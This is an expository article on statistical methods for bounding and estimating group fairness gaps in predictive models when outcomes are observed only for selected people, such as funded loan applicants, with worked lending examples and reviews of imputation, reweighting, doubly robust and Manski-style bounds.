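# Bounding group gaps in a model's predictive performance when outcomes are seen only for some people

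## Why outcomes are missing and what an auditor compares

Banks, courts and hospitals use statistical models to predict events such as loan defaults, missed court dates and heart attacks. To check such a model, an auditor compares its predictions with what happened. Often the outcomes are recorded for only some people, because an earlier decision determined whose outcome could be observed. A bank, for example, sees whether applicants default only if it lends to them. Researchers have called this situation selective labels since a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and co-authors. A label is the recorded outcome from which a model learns.

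The problem gets worse when an auditor asks whether a model works equally well for two groups, such as men and women or richer and poorer applicants. If past decisions left one group with fewer recorded outcomes, the records can systematically misrepresent the model's performance on that group. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) connects this danger to the wider statistical problem of missing data.

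Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe three settings where outcomes are seen only for some people. In consumer lending, default is visible only if the bank offered a loan and the applicant took it. In pretrial release, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court. In medical testing, a doctor decides whether to order a cardiac stress test or a lab test, and the hospital has a diagnosis only for the patients who were tested. Rambachan and colleagues obtained 372,346 personal loan applications from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third ended in a loan, so roughly a quarter of a million have no repayment record.

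The missing outcomes are also the ones that someone judging a new model most needs. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When the software predicted default on a loan that a human officer had made, the repayment file showed whether the prediction was right. But the software could not be checked where it was more lenient than the officers, because no loan had been made. A lender that hopes to extend credit to more people wants to know about exactly those applicants.

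Missing outcomes are also a problem for regulators. The EU's AI Act calls for appropriate accuracy in high-risk AI systems, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that a figure computed from observed outcomes alone may overstate accuracy where it matters most. For example, if the defendants whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended if released, a tool that rated them dangerous was wrong about all of them, but a test on released defendants counts none of those errors.

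### Notation

For each person, X stands for the recorded characteristics (income, credit history, prior convictions) and G for the group. The past decision D equals 1 if it revealed the outcome, as a loan or a release does, and 0 if it did not. People with D = 1 are the seen cases, and people with D = 0 are the unseen cases. The true outcome Y* equals 1 if the person defaulted, or would have defaulted if given the loan, and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains the recorded outcome, Y = D × Y*, rather than Y* itself.

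That product, Y, is 0 both for a borrower who repaid and for an applicant who never got a loan, so averaging Y over all applicants counts everyone without a loan as if they had repaid.

Some unseen outcomes exist but stay hidden, while others never come about, and the arithmetic is the same for both. A patient either had a heart attack or did not, whether or not anyone ran the test. A default on a loan that nobody made is hypothetical, and it depends on the assumed size and terms of the loan, which an auditor ought to state. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of outcome, and its framework handles both.

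Finally, s(X) is the model's score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that Y* = 1. Users often turn it into a yes or no by flagging everyone whose score reaches some threshold. The score under audit need not have influenced the past decision D. It may come from a new model that the lender is considering.

### The measures and the gap

"Works equally well" can mean several things, and the audit literature uses several measures.

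| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | The average squared difference between the score and the true outcome | A score of 0.3 adds 0.49 if the person defaults and 0.09 if the person repays |
| Accuracy | The share of people for whom flag and true outcome agree | 82 correct verdicts on 100 people give 0.82 |
| True positive rate | The share flagged among people whose true outcome is 1 | Flagging 6 of 10 defaulters gives 0.60 |
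| False positive rate | The share flagged among people whose true outcome is 0 | Flagging 9 of 60 repayers gives 0.15 |
| Calibration | The true outcome rate among people whose scores fall in a given band | If 15% of people scored between 0.1 and 0.2 default, the scores in that band are about right |
| Area under the ROC curve | The chance that a random defaulter has a higher score than a random repayer, counting a tie as half | 0.5 is no better than a coin toss; at 0.7 the defaulter ranks higher in 70 of 100 such pairs |

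The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, so the area under it summarizes how well the model ranks people without depending on a single threshold.

Missing outcomes affect these measures in two ways. Because Y* is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the squared error for one person is s(X)² + (1 − 2s(X)) × Y*. Since s(X) is known for everybody, each person with a missing outcome adds one of two known amounts to the total, s(X)² or (1 − s(X))², regardless of the other missing outcomes. The same is true of accuracy and calibration.

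The true positive rate is harder to handle. It is the number of defaulters the model flagged divided by the total number of defaulters. Unseen people can count toward both numbers, so the auditor knows neither. An unseen applicant who would have defaulted raises the rate if the model flagged that person and lowers it if not (unless the rate is already 1 or 0). An unseen applicant who would have repaid does not change it. The false positive rate has the same problem with repayers in place of defaulters, and so does the area under the ROC curve, which is computed from both rates.

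The performance gap is the chosen measure for the first group minus the same measure for the second, computed over everyone the model scores. A positive gap can mean better or worse performance for the first group, depending on the measure. In the true positive rate, it means that the model catches a larger share of the first group's defaulters, while in mean squared error it means that the model predicts worse for that group.

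Measuring performance over everyone the model scores is a choice, and lenders have often chosen a narrower population. The "known good-bad" approach in credit scoring treats the people with loans as if they were the whole population of interest. That would be reasonable for a model that the bank applies only to existing borrowers. But a model that screens new applicants will score the kinds of people whom earlier decisions kept out, so Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) measure disparities over the full population in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. They warn that testing a model on different people from those it will serve can be badly misleading, especially about fairness.

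Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not imply a gap of zero in the population. In one of their cases, the auditor examines the lending rule itself and asks what share of creditworthy people it approves in each group. Among approved applicants that share is 100% in both groups, so the gap is always zero, however the lender treated everybody else.

Some comparisons don't require outcomes. For example, an auditor can compute exactly what share of each group the model flags.

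### Unobserved confounding

If a bank granted loans by lottery, the missing outcomes would do little harm, since the borrowers would resemble the other applicants. But real decisions are made for reasons, some of which are not recorded in the data. Unobserved confounding occurs when a factor missing from the data affected both the past decision and the outcome.

Suppose two applicants have identical files at a bank, with the same income, occupation and credit history. The bank offers each of them a loan at 14.9% a year, the median rate in the Australian data. One accepts. The other borrows from a rival lender, which has years of records of her savings and offers her 9%. Her savings made her more likely to decline the first bank's offer and less likely to default, but they aren't in that bank's file. The first bank records D = 0 and never learns that she would have repaid.

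Suppose 100 applicants share this file. Sixty accept the loan, and 6 of them default. The other 40 go to rivals, and 1 of them would have defaulted. The true default rate for this kind of applicant is 7%, but the bank's records show 10%.

The error can as easily run the other way. Loan officers notice things in an interview that they do not write down, which D’Amour calls "intangibles". If an officer had refused those forty applicants on a well-founded hunch, and 10 of them would have defaulted, the true rate would be 16 in 100. The seen data are the same in both stories: 60 loans and 6 defaults. Written out, the rate the auditor wants is

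P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = P(D = 1 | X = x) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x) + P(D = 0 | X = x) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x).

The data give the first three numbers on the right (0.6, 0.10 and 0.4) but not the last, the default rate among applicants with this file whose outcomes are unseen.

A bank cannot solve this problem just by documenting its own approval rules. Rambachan and colleagues observe that researchers may model the bank's decision to offer a loan well and still struggle to reason about the applicant's decision to accept it. A comparison between groups depends on whether this hidden process differs between them. If rival lenders compete hard for the safest applicants in one group and ignore the other group, the default rate in the bank's records will be less accurate for the first group, and that alone can make a performance gap appear, vanish or change sign.

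### The identified set

An auditor who does not guess the missing number still knows that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting 0 and 1 into the formula shows that the default rate for this file is between 6% and 46%, a range that includes the 7% and 16% from the two stories. This interval is an identified set, meaning all the values of a quantity that fit the data and the stated assumptions, however large the sample. Manski worked out bounds of this sort for missing outcomes in general.

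A confidence interval accounts for a different kind of uncertainty, sampling error, which arises because the people in the sample may differ from the population they came from. The interval narrows as the sample grows. With 100 applicants, the margin of error around the lower endpoint, 0.06, is roughly 0.05 on either side. With a million applicants, it is about 0.0005. The distance between the two endpoints is 0.40 in both cases because, if the bank and its customers behave as before, each new batch of applications has the same proportion of cases with unseen outcomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes identification as the study of difficulties that "persist when sample size grows without bound", and adds that these are often the dominant ones.

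Econometricians have made this separation since Koopmans defined identification in 1949, but it is a convention. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) instead treats people outside the sample as another kind of missing data and analyzes both kinds with the same tools. The convention is still useful to an auditor because the two kinds have different remedies.

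Confusing them can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. For example, *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (Fankhauser and Peled, 2026) relates on-time high-school graduation to people's discount rates, which measure how strongly a person prefers money now to more money later. The data give only a range for each person's rate. Conventional methods yield a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the interval includes zero once the calculation allows for every possibility the ranges leave open.

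An auditor can shrink an identified set by using another kind of data, such as loans granted at random to some applicants whom the bank would normally refuse, or by making an assumption about the unseen cases. In the second case, the smaller set is only as credible as the assumption. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the usual approach, which is to find the set that the data alone allow, then add assumptions step by step and report how each one changes the set. The auditor must also estimate the set's endpoints from a sample, so a full report includes a confidence interval around the identified set.

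### An invented lender

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 past applicants in each of two groups, A and B. It funded some of them. It now runs a new risk model on all 2,000, and the model flags some as risky.

| Group | Past decision | Model's verdict | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Funded | Flagged | 160 | 48 |
| A | Funded | Not flagged | 640 | 32 |
| A | Unfunded | Flagged | 150 | Unknown |
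| A | Unfunded | Not flagged | 50 | Unknown |
| B | Funded | Flagged | 100 | 25 |
| B | Funded | Not flagged | 400 | 25 |
| B | Unfunded | Flagged | 350 | Unknown |
| B | Unfunded | Not flagged | 150 | Unknown |

In group A, 80 funded applicants defaulted, and the model had flagged 48 of them, a true positive rate of 0.60. In group B, it had flagged 25 of the 50 funded applicants who defaulted, a rate of 0.50. The gap, A minus B, is +0.10, so the model appears to be better at spotting future defaulters in group A. The groups look similar on the other measures: accuracy is 0.82 in group A and 0.80 in group B, the false positive rates are about 0.16 and 0.17, and one in ten funded applicants defaulted in each group.

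With only 130 defaults in the table, sampling error alone would give that +0.10 a 95% margin of about ±0.18. To keep sampling error separate from the missing outcomes, it is best to read the counts as shares of a much larger population, in which the +0.10 is exact for funded applicants.

This gap is exact only for the funded applicants, and the auditor wants the gap among all 2,000 applicants. The lender never saw outcomes for the unfunded applicants, who make up a fifth of group A and half of group B. The model flags as risky only 20% of the funded applicants in each group, but 75% of the unfunded applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B, so most of the applicants it flags have no observed outcome.

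## Correcting for observed differences only

The simplest way to fill in missing outcomes is to assume that seen and unseen cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome. This no-hidden-difference assumption (the literature calls it unconfoundedness, or missing at random) shrinks the identified set to a single number. In symbols,

P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

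For the 100 applicants who share a file, the auditor assumes that the 40 whose outcomes are unseen would default at the same rate as the borrowers. This replaces the range of 6% to 46% with a single estimate of 10%. That estimate is wrong in both stories about these applicants, where the true rates are 7% and 16%.

Under this assumption, funded and unfunded applicants can differ greatly, as long as the records capture every difference that matters. It is easiest to defend when a lender has always followed a documented scorecard. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that it fails when staff overrule the scorecard because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

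### The invented lender, corrected

For the hypothetical lender, the recorded characteristics are the applicant's group and the model's prediction. For each combination of the two, the auditor applies the funded applicants' default rate to the unfunded applicants.

| Group | Verdict | Default rate, funded | Unfunded applicants | Imputed defaults | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged | 30% | 150 | 45 | 93 |
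| A | Not flagged | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 34.5 |
| B | Flagged | 25% | 350 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| B | Not flagged | 6.25% | 150 | 9.4 | 34.4 |

The true positive rate is now 93/127.5 = 0.729 in group A and 112.5/146.9 = 0.766 in group B. The gap was +0.10 among funded applicants and is -0.037 among all applicants, so the model appears slightly better at identifying future defaulters in group B.

The gap changes sign because the lender funded 52% of the flagged applicants in group A but only 22% of those in group B, so its records omit a larger share of the defaulters the model flags in group B. The true positive rate depends on the ratio of defaulters the model flags to defaulters it misses. Among funded applicants, that ratio was 48 to 32 in group A and 25 to 25 in group B. Once the auditor accounts for the missing defaulters, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.7 in group A and from 1 to 3.3 in group B.

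Two other measures, which were nearly equal across the groups in the lender's records, are now much worse for group B. The false positive rates, about 0.16 and 0.17 among funded applicants, rise to 0.25 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Accuracy falls to 0.75 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

### Three ways to compute the correction

An auditor can do this by hand with four cells. Real files contain dozens or thousands of characteristics, and few applicants match exactly, so the auditor needs a statistical model.

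In **imputation**, the auditor fits a model of the outcome on the seen cases and uses its predicted probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. Coston and colleagues, who use imputed outcomes to search for fairer lending models, describe two versions. One fills in only the unseen cases, and the other also replaces the recorded outcomes, which smooths out the noise in individual zeros and ones. Both versions need an outcome model that is accurate for the kinds of people who are rare among the seen cases.

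**Reweighting** uses a model of the past decision instead. The auditor estimates each person's probability of selection, e(X) = P(D = 1 | X), and counts each person whose outcome was seen 1/e(X) times. The lender funded 100 of the 450 flagged applicants in group B, so each funded applicant counts as 4.5 people, and the 25 who defaulted count as 112.5, as before. Medical statisticians do the same arithmetic when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives an example in which doctors verified 109 of 111 patients with a given pair of screening results, so 8 confirmed cases count as 8 × 111/109, or about 8.15. Reweighting requires a correct model of selection, and its estimates become unstable when some probabilities are tiny, because a few people then receive most of the total weight.

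Both methods require that every type of person have some chance of being selected, a condition called positivity or overlap. If the lender never funded anyone with a recent bankruptcy, there is no observed default rate to apply to applicants with one. Reweighting then fails visibly, because the weight would be one divided by zero. Imputation's failure is easier to miss, because the model still produces a prediction by extrapolating from people without bankruptcies. An auditor can at least check the data for such gaps.

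The **doubly robust** method combines the two models. Writing m(X) for the predicted default probability, the auditor gives each applicant the value

m(X) + (D / e(X)) × (Y − m(X)).

For a case whose outcome is unseen, the second term is zero, so the value is just the prediction. For a seen case, the second term adds the prediction's error, weighted up to account for similar people whose outcomes are unseen. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) builds performance measures from these values. To calculate a group's true positive rate, the auditor sums the values over the group's flagged applicants and divides by the sum over everyone in the group.

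The 310 flagged applicants in group A show why the combination helps. Suppose the outcome model puts their default rate at 20% when the right figure is 30%. Imputing for all 310 gives 62 defaults. But 48 of the 160 funded applicants defaulted where the model predicted 32, and each funded applicant has a weight of 1.9375, so the second term adds 16 × 1.9375 = 31 and restores the total of 93. Now suppose the outcome model is right and the weight is wrong, say 3. The funded applicants default exactly as often as predicted, so the wrong weight multiplies a difference of zero and the total is again 93. The total is wrong only when both the outcome model and the weight are wrong, which here gives 62 + 16 × 3 = 110.

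The remaining error is a product of the two models' errors. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives the same product form for demographic parity, where the two models predict a person's group and outcome. The product of two fairly small errors is very small, so auditors can use flexible machine learning for both models and still get valid confidence intervals in large samples.

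### How well the corrections work

Coston and colleagues used 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and simulated the funding decisions and defaults, so they knew every outcome. When they tested models only on funded applicants, the disparities between disadvantaged regions and the rest looked smaller than they were among all applicants. They designed the simulation so that the no-hidden-difference assumption held.

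The choice of evaluation method can also change whether a model appears well calibrated by race. Coston, Mishler and colleagues studied over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls to investigate. They built a model to predict whether a family would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated. The model appeared poorly calibrated by race when they compared its predictions with recorded outcomes, but well calibrated when they used the doubly robust evaluation. Screeners had investigated Black families more often, and investigation lowered the chance of another report, so the raw comparison counted correct predictions as mistakes.

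Nobody knows the true answer for those families, but Kozodoi and colleagues had rarer evidence because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. The researchers used the normal loans to estimate a scorecard's performance, then checked the estimates against its performance on the random loans. For the area under the ROC curve, the typical error was 0.123 when they ignored rejected applicants and 0.128 when they reweighted. For the scorecard's mean squared error, the corresponding figures were 0.031 and 0.035, and the doubly robust method was off by 0.051.

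This is a poor result, and hidden differences are probably not the main reason. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, and the researchers suspect that its records captured most of the factors behind them. They attribute the doubly robust result to the difficulty of modeling 2,409 characteristics and to changes they had to make to fit the method to lending. Imputation did far better when they drew the missing outcomes from default probabilities based on the lender's earlier scores, which cut the error in the area under the curve to 0.011. The study did not compare demographic groups, but it shows that a correction can fail even when its central assumption is plausible.

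### Models adjusted to be fair on selected data

A common way to correct an unfair model is to set a separate score threshold for each group, so that the model approves the same share of creditworthy people in each. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that because of selection, a model adjusted this way using only people whose outcomes are seen can remain unfair in the full population.

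Suppose the adjusted model approves 80% of creditworthy past borrowers in each of two groups. Among all applicants, it approves 75% of the creditworthy people in the first group and 60% in the second. The new gap is 15 points because the rate fell by 5 points in the first group and 20 in the second. The gap returns whenever moving from people whose outcomes are seen to everyone changes the two groups' rates by different amounts.

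Kallus and Zhou trace such differences to a "disparate benefit of the doubt". If a lender funded people with weak files in the first group but only the strongest applicants in the second, the creditworthy borrowers on record from the second group will have unusually high scores. A threshold based on those scores is too strict for the rest of the group, so it again disadvantages the people whom the lender treated harshly before.

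They prove this under two conditions. The stronger one requires that, in the favored group, creditworthy people among the seen cases score lower than creditworthy people in general, and that they score higher in the other group. Then no pair of thresholds that equalizes the rates on seen data can favor the disadvantaged group, and at least one pair harms it. But a sensible lender prefers high scores in both groups, so this condition will seldom hold. The weaker condition requires only that the approval rate fall further in the disadvantaged group throughout some range of thresholds, and it guarantees harm within that range. In their simulated loan market, the weaker condition covered every adjusted model that approved between 58% and 95% of creditworthy borrowers.

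Which group is harmed can depend on who is missing from the data. In real credit card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the customers with the lowest incomes and found a range of adjusted models that would disadvantage younger people. When they instead removed those with the lowest income per dependent, the adjusted models would disadvantage older people. If selection depends only on group membership, no new gap appears, because the seen members of each group are a random sample of that group.

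Their main example is stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping, questioning and sometimes searching people on suspicion. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops turned up no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict who was innocent, using data on people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon. They then adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop data. A second version equalized error rates across racial groups for both innocent and guilty people, and targeted 14% of the innocent. The table gives their estimates for the city's whole population.

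| Group | First version (11% in stop data) | Second version (14% in stop data) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% |
| Black | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% |
| Other | 16% | 17% |

Kallus and Zhou calculated these citywide figures by using census data to weight each combination of race and police precinct by its share of the city's population relative to its share of stops, with weights capped at 10. They assumed that, within each combination, other characteristics, including officers' reasons for suspicion, were distributed the same way among all residents as among people stopped. That is hard to believe, since officers stop people who look suspicious to them. The study shows convincingly that error rates can be equal across groups in the stop data but unequal citywide, but the sizes of the gaps are much less certain.

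### Errors in the imputed outcomes

Imputation brings its own errors into the comparison between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how. In each group, let r be the share of people rejected and ε the average error of the imputed outcomes among them. For a gap in outcome rates,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Equal prediction errors in the two groups therefore do not cancel out unless the rejection rates are equal too. The invented lender left 20% of group A and 50% of group B unfunded. If the imputed default rates for unfunded applicants are 10 percentage points too low in both groups, the overall rate is 2 points too low in group A and 5 points too low in group B. The measured gap in default rates, A minus B, is then -1.9 points, while the true gap is -4.9 points.

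The error term changes sign when the metric is accuracy. The error instead multiplies each group's rate when the metric is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts. A decision maker who watches only the measured gap may therefore shrink it by exploiting the predictor's mistakes, without improving the true gap.

Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that also limits this error. It accepts some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, which keeps rejected people from becoming too different from those with known outcomes. They tested it in simulations of lending, bail and school admission, with a target gap of at most 0.05. In lending, the true gap in the share of qualified people accepted was 0.30 to 0.41 for four methods that relied on accepted cases, 0.05 for a method given every outcome, and 0.03 for the new algorithm. However, the lender's total reward was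 about a quarter lower with the new algorithm than with the four methods. The new algorithm's gap was 0.05 in the bail simulation and 0.12 in school admission, where no method met the target. In all three simulations, decisions depended only on recorded characteristics, so there were no unrecorded differences to correct for.

### Why seen data cannot test the assumption

Testing the outcome model on borrowers left out of training shows whether it predicts well for borrowers, but not whether applicants with the same files but no loans would have behaved the same way. Coston, Mishler and colleagues call the belief that they would "an untestable assumption", though they think it reasonable for the child welfare hotline, where the data contain most of what screeners knew.

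Agreement between methods does not rule out bias either, because methods that share an assumption can all be wrong together. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* reports such agreement in a prostate screening study, where a standard correction and two forms of imputation gave similar estimates. The doubly robust method protects against a mistake in one of its two models, but not against a characteristic missing from both. In a simulation in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, every estimator became more biased as a hidden variable's influence on both selection and outcomes grew.

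The invented lender's corrected gap has the same weakness. Suppose many flagged applicants in group B went to cheaper rivals, and the 350 without loans would have defaulted at a rate of 15%, not 25%. The true positive rate in group B would then be 77.5/111.9 = 0.693, and the gap would be +0.037 instead of -0.037, even though the records of the funded applicants would be the same.

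## Bounds with no assumption about the missing outcomes

The range of 6% to 46% for the 100 applicants who share a file came from setting every missing outcome to 0 and then to 1. An auditor can bound a performance measure similarly, by filling in the missing outcomes to make it as low as possible and then as high as possible. Manski (1988) introduced this approach in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. Until the early 1970s, researchers had almost always made the no-hidden-difference assumption. Economists who came to doubt it mostly turned to detailed models of how people get selected. Manski instead assumed only that the outcome lies between known limits.

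Manski's example is a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Investigators interviewed 106 men and 31 women in late December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to learn who had found a home. They located 64 of the men, of whom 21 had a home, and 14 of the women, of whom 3 did. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share of men with a home is 21/106, or 20%. If all of them did, it is 63/106, or 59%. The same arithmetic gives 10% to 65% for women. These ranges are wide, but at least two in five of the men were still homeless, regardless of why the others could not be found.

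The comparison between the sexes is much less certain. Among the people located, men were ahead, 33% to 21%. Among everyone interviewed, the difference could be anywhere from 45 percentage points in the women's favor (65% for women, 20% for men) to 50 points in the men's (59% for men, 10% for women).

This calculation is so simple that it could have appeared decades earlier. Manski suggests that econometricians wanted single answers and regarded bounds as "hard to estimate and rarely informative". They were also preoccupied with wages, which have no obvious upper limit. If a missing wage can be arbitrarily high, so can the average wage. The share of workers who earn less than a given amount still has bounds, because each worker either earns less than that amount or doesn't. The same approach helps an auditor of a model that predicts the money lost on a loan. The average squared error may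 have no upper bound, but the auditor can bound how often the model correctly predicts a loss above $5,000.

### Accuracy

For a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy is the easiest measure to bound. Let c be the share of the whole group whose outcome is recorded and matches the model's prediction, and let u be the share whose outcome is missing. Accuracy is between c, if the model is wrong about everyone whose outcome is missing, and c + u, if it is right about all of them.

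In group A, the invented lender's model was right about 48 funded applicants who defaulted and 608 who repaid, or 656 of 1,000 people. Outcomes for another 200 are unseen, so accuracy lies in [0.656, 0.856]. In group B, the model was right about 25 + 375 = 400 people and outcomes for 500 are unseen, so accuracy lies in [0.400, 0.900].

The gap, A minus B, is smallest when A has its lowest accuracy and B its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

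0.656 − 0.900 = −0.244 and 0.856 − 0.400 = 0.456.

The range is 0.70 wide, which is the sum of the shares of unseen outcomes in the two groups, 0.20 and 0.50. The gap among funded applicants was +0.02, but the width doesn't depend on this or anything else about the recorded outcomes.

More detailed records would not narrow the range either. Suppose the auditor splits group A by the model's verdict. Of the 310 flagged applicants, the model is right about at least 48 and at most 198. Of the 690 others, it is right about at least 608 and at most 658. These add up to the same totals as before, 656 and 856. The auditor could also split the group by income, occupation and any number of other characteristics and get the same totals. Such characteristics can narrow the range only if the auditor assumes that an unseen person's outcome is related to the outcomes of similar people.

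The bounds show where the uncertainty is greatest. Among the Minneapolis men, Manski estimated the chance of having a home at 24% to 55% for those whose best job had paid $50 a week, and at 23% to 66% for those whose best job had paid $600. The second range is wider because the investigators had lost touch with more of the higher earners.

### Mean squared error

In the squared-error formula, a default adds 1 − 2s more than a repayment, where s is the person's score. A default therefore adds more error than a repayment when the score is below one half, less when it is above one half, and the same amount, 0.25, when it is exactly one half.

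To find a group's highest possible error, the auditor gives each unseen person the outcome farther from the score. The nearer outcome gives the lowest. The width of the range is

E[(1 − D) × |1 − 2s(X)| | G = g],

where E means the average over the group. Each unseen person contributes at most 1 to that average, and less if the score is near one half. The range is therefore never wider than the unseen share, and for a rare event it is nearly that wide, since most scores are close to 0.

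Suppose the invented lender's model gives a score of 0.30 to everyone it flags and 0.05 to everyone else. The 800 funded applicants in group A have a total squared error of 64.0. Each flagged applicant without a loan adds 0.09 if the missing outcome is 0 and 0.49 if it is 1, and each unflagged one adds 0.0025 or 0.9025. Group A's mean squared error therefore lies in [0.078, 0.183] and group B's in [0.074, 0.349], so the gap (A minus B) is between −0.272 and 0.108.

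With these scores, the error is lowest if no unseen applicant would have defaulted, while accuracy is highest if all the flagged ones would have. The measures differ because the lender flags people at a score well below one half. If a flagged applicant with a predicted probability of 0.30 defaults, the flag counts as correct, but the error is larger than if the applicant had repaid, because 0.30 is further from 1 than from 0. An auditor who reports both measures should not describe the favorable ends of the two ranges as a single best case.

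### True and false positive rates

With the true positive rate, the auditor does not know the denominator. Let S be the number of recorded defaulters whom the model flagged and M the number it missed. Let U₁ be the number of unseen people it flagged and U₀ the number it did not. If h of the flagged unseen people and k of the unflagged ones would have defaulted, the rate is

(S + h) / (S + h + M + k).

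The rate rises with h and falls with k. The maximum therefore makes every flagged unseen person a defaulter and every unflagged one a repayer, and the minimum does the reverse:

lowest rate = S / (S + M + U₀), highest rate = (S + U₁) / (S + M + U₁).

The lower and upper bounds on the rate are 48/130 = 0.369 and 198/230 = 0.861 for group A, and 25/200 = 0.125 and 375/400 = 0.938 for group B. The gap, A minus B, therefore lies between 0.369 − 0.938 = −0.568 and 0.861 − 0.125 = 0.736 (the subtractions use unrounded rates).

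The false positive rate works the same way, with repayers in place of defaulters. It is highest when the flagged unseen people would all have repaid and the unflagged ones would all have defaulted. In group A, 112 of the 720 funded applicants who repaid had been flagged, so the rate lies between 112/770 = 0.145 and 262/870 = 0.301. In group B, it lies between 75/600 = 0.125 and 425/800 = 0.531.

An auditor may also want the default rate among flagged applicants, which is a check of calibration. The number of flagged applicants is known, so the bounds are as simple as those for accuracy. Between 48 and 198 of group A's 310 flagged applicants default, and between 25 and 375 of group B's 450.

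| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap, funded only | Gap, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | [0.656, 0.856] | [0.400, 0.900] | +0.02 | [−0.244, 0.456] |
| Mean squared error | [0.078, 0.183] | [0.074, 0.349] | −0.005 | [−0.272, 0.108] |
| True positive rate | [0.369, 0.861] | [0.125, 0.938] | +0.10 | [−0.568, 0.736] |
| False positive rate | [0.145, 0.301] | [0.125, 0.531] | −0.01 | [−0.386, 0.176] |
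| Default rate among flagged | [0.155, 0.639] | [0.056, 0.833] | +0.05 | [−0.678, 0.583] |

If the model is right about every unseen person in a group, that group has its highest possible accuracy and true positive rate and its lowest possible false positive rate. If the model is wrong about all of them, the group has the opposite extremes. The worst case for group B on all three measures therefore occurs when the model is right about everyone unseen in group A and wrong about everyone unseen in group B, so an auditor can report the three together.

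Both error rates are examples of a more general form. Let q(x) be the unknown default rate among unseen people with characteristics x, and let f(X) be 1 for people the model flags and 0 for the rest. With Y as the recorded outcome, which is 0 for everyone unseen, a group's true positive rate is

E[f(X) × (Y + (1 − D) × q(X)) | G = g] / E[Y + (1 − D) × q(X) | G = g].

The numerator and denominator are both linear in the unknown q, so the ratio is linear-fractional. For the false positive rate, the auditor replaces q with 1 − q and Y with D − Y, which marks the recorded repayers.

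The same formula covers measures in which f can take values other than 0 and 1. If f is the score, the ratio is the average score among defaulters. Adding a defaulter raises that average only if their score is above it. To find the maximum, the auditor starts with the recorded defaulters and adds people with unseen outcomes in order of score, highest first, until the next person would lower the average. Starting from the lowest score gives the minimum. With a yes-or-no flag, this procedure reduces to the rule above.

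### Subtracting one group's range from the other's

The range for each gap in the table comes from subtracting opposite ends of the two groups' ranges. It certainly contains the true gap, but it could also contain values that no set of missing outcomes would produce. Bounds that contain no such values are called sharp, and bounds that are valid but may be too wide are called outer bounds. Rambachan and colleagues subtract group ranges in this way and claim only an outer bound for the gap in true positive rates.

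A short derivation that goes beyond their result shows when the subtraction is sharp. Suppose group is one of the characteristics on which the missing default rates may depend, and write q_A(x) and q_B(x) for the rates in the two groups. Group A's true positive rate, T_A, depends only on q_A, and group B's, T_B, only on q_B. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, any choice of q_A is compatible with any choice of q_B. The auditor can therefore maximize the first rate and minimize the second separately:

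max (T_A − T_B) = max T_A − min T_B.

The smallest gap follows in the same way. Every value in between is also possible, because the gap passes through all of them as the missing rates move gradually from one extreme to the other. The ranges in the table are therefore sharp. The argument does not require the model to use group as an input. If a lender has to leave group out of its model, an auditor can still allow the missing default rates to differ by group.

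Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove a similar result for a related problem. They study programs such as job training, where an agency most wants to reach people who would find work only with the training. No one can observe who these people are, because each person either was trained or was not. Kallus and Zhou put limits on the unknown share of people whom the program would harm. When each group has its own limits, any possible rate for one group can occur with any possible rate for the other, so one can find the largest and smallest possible gaps by solving a separate problem for each group.

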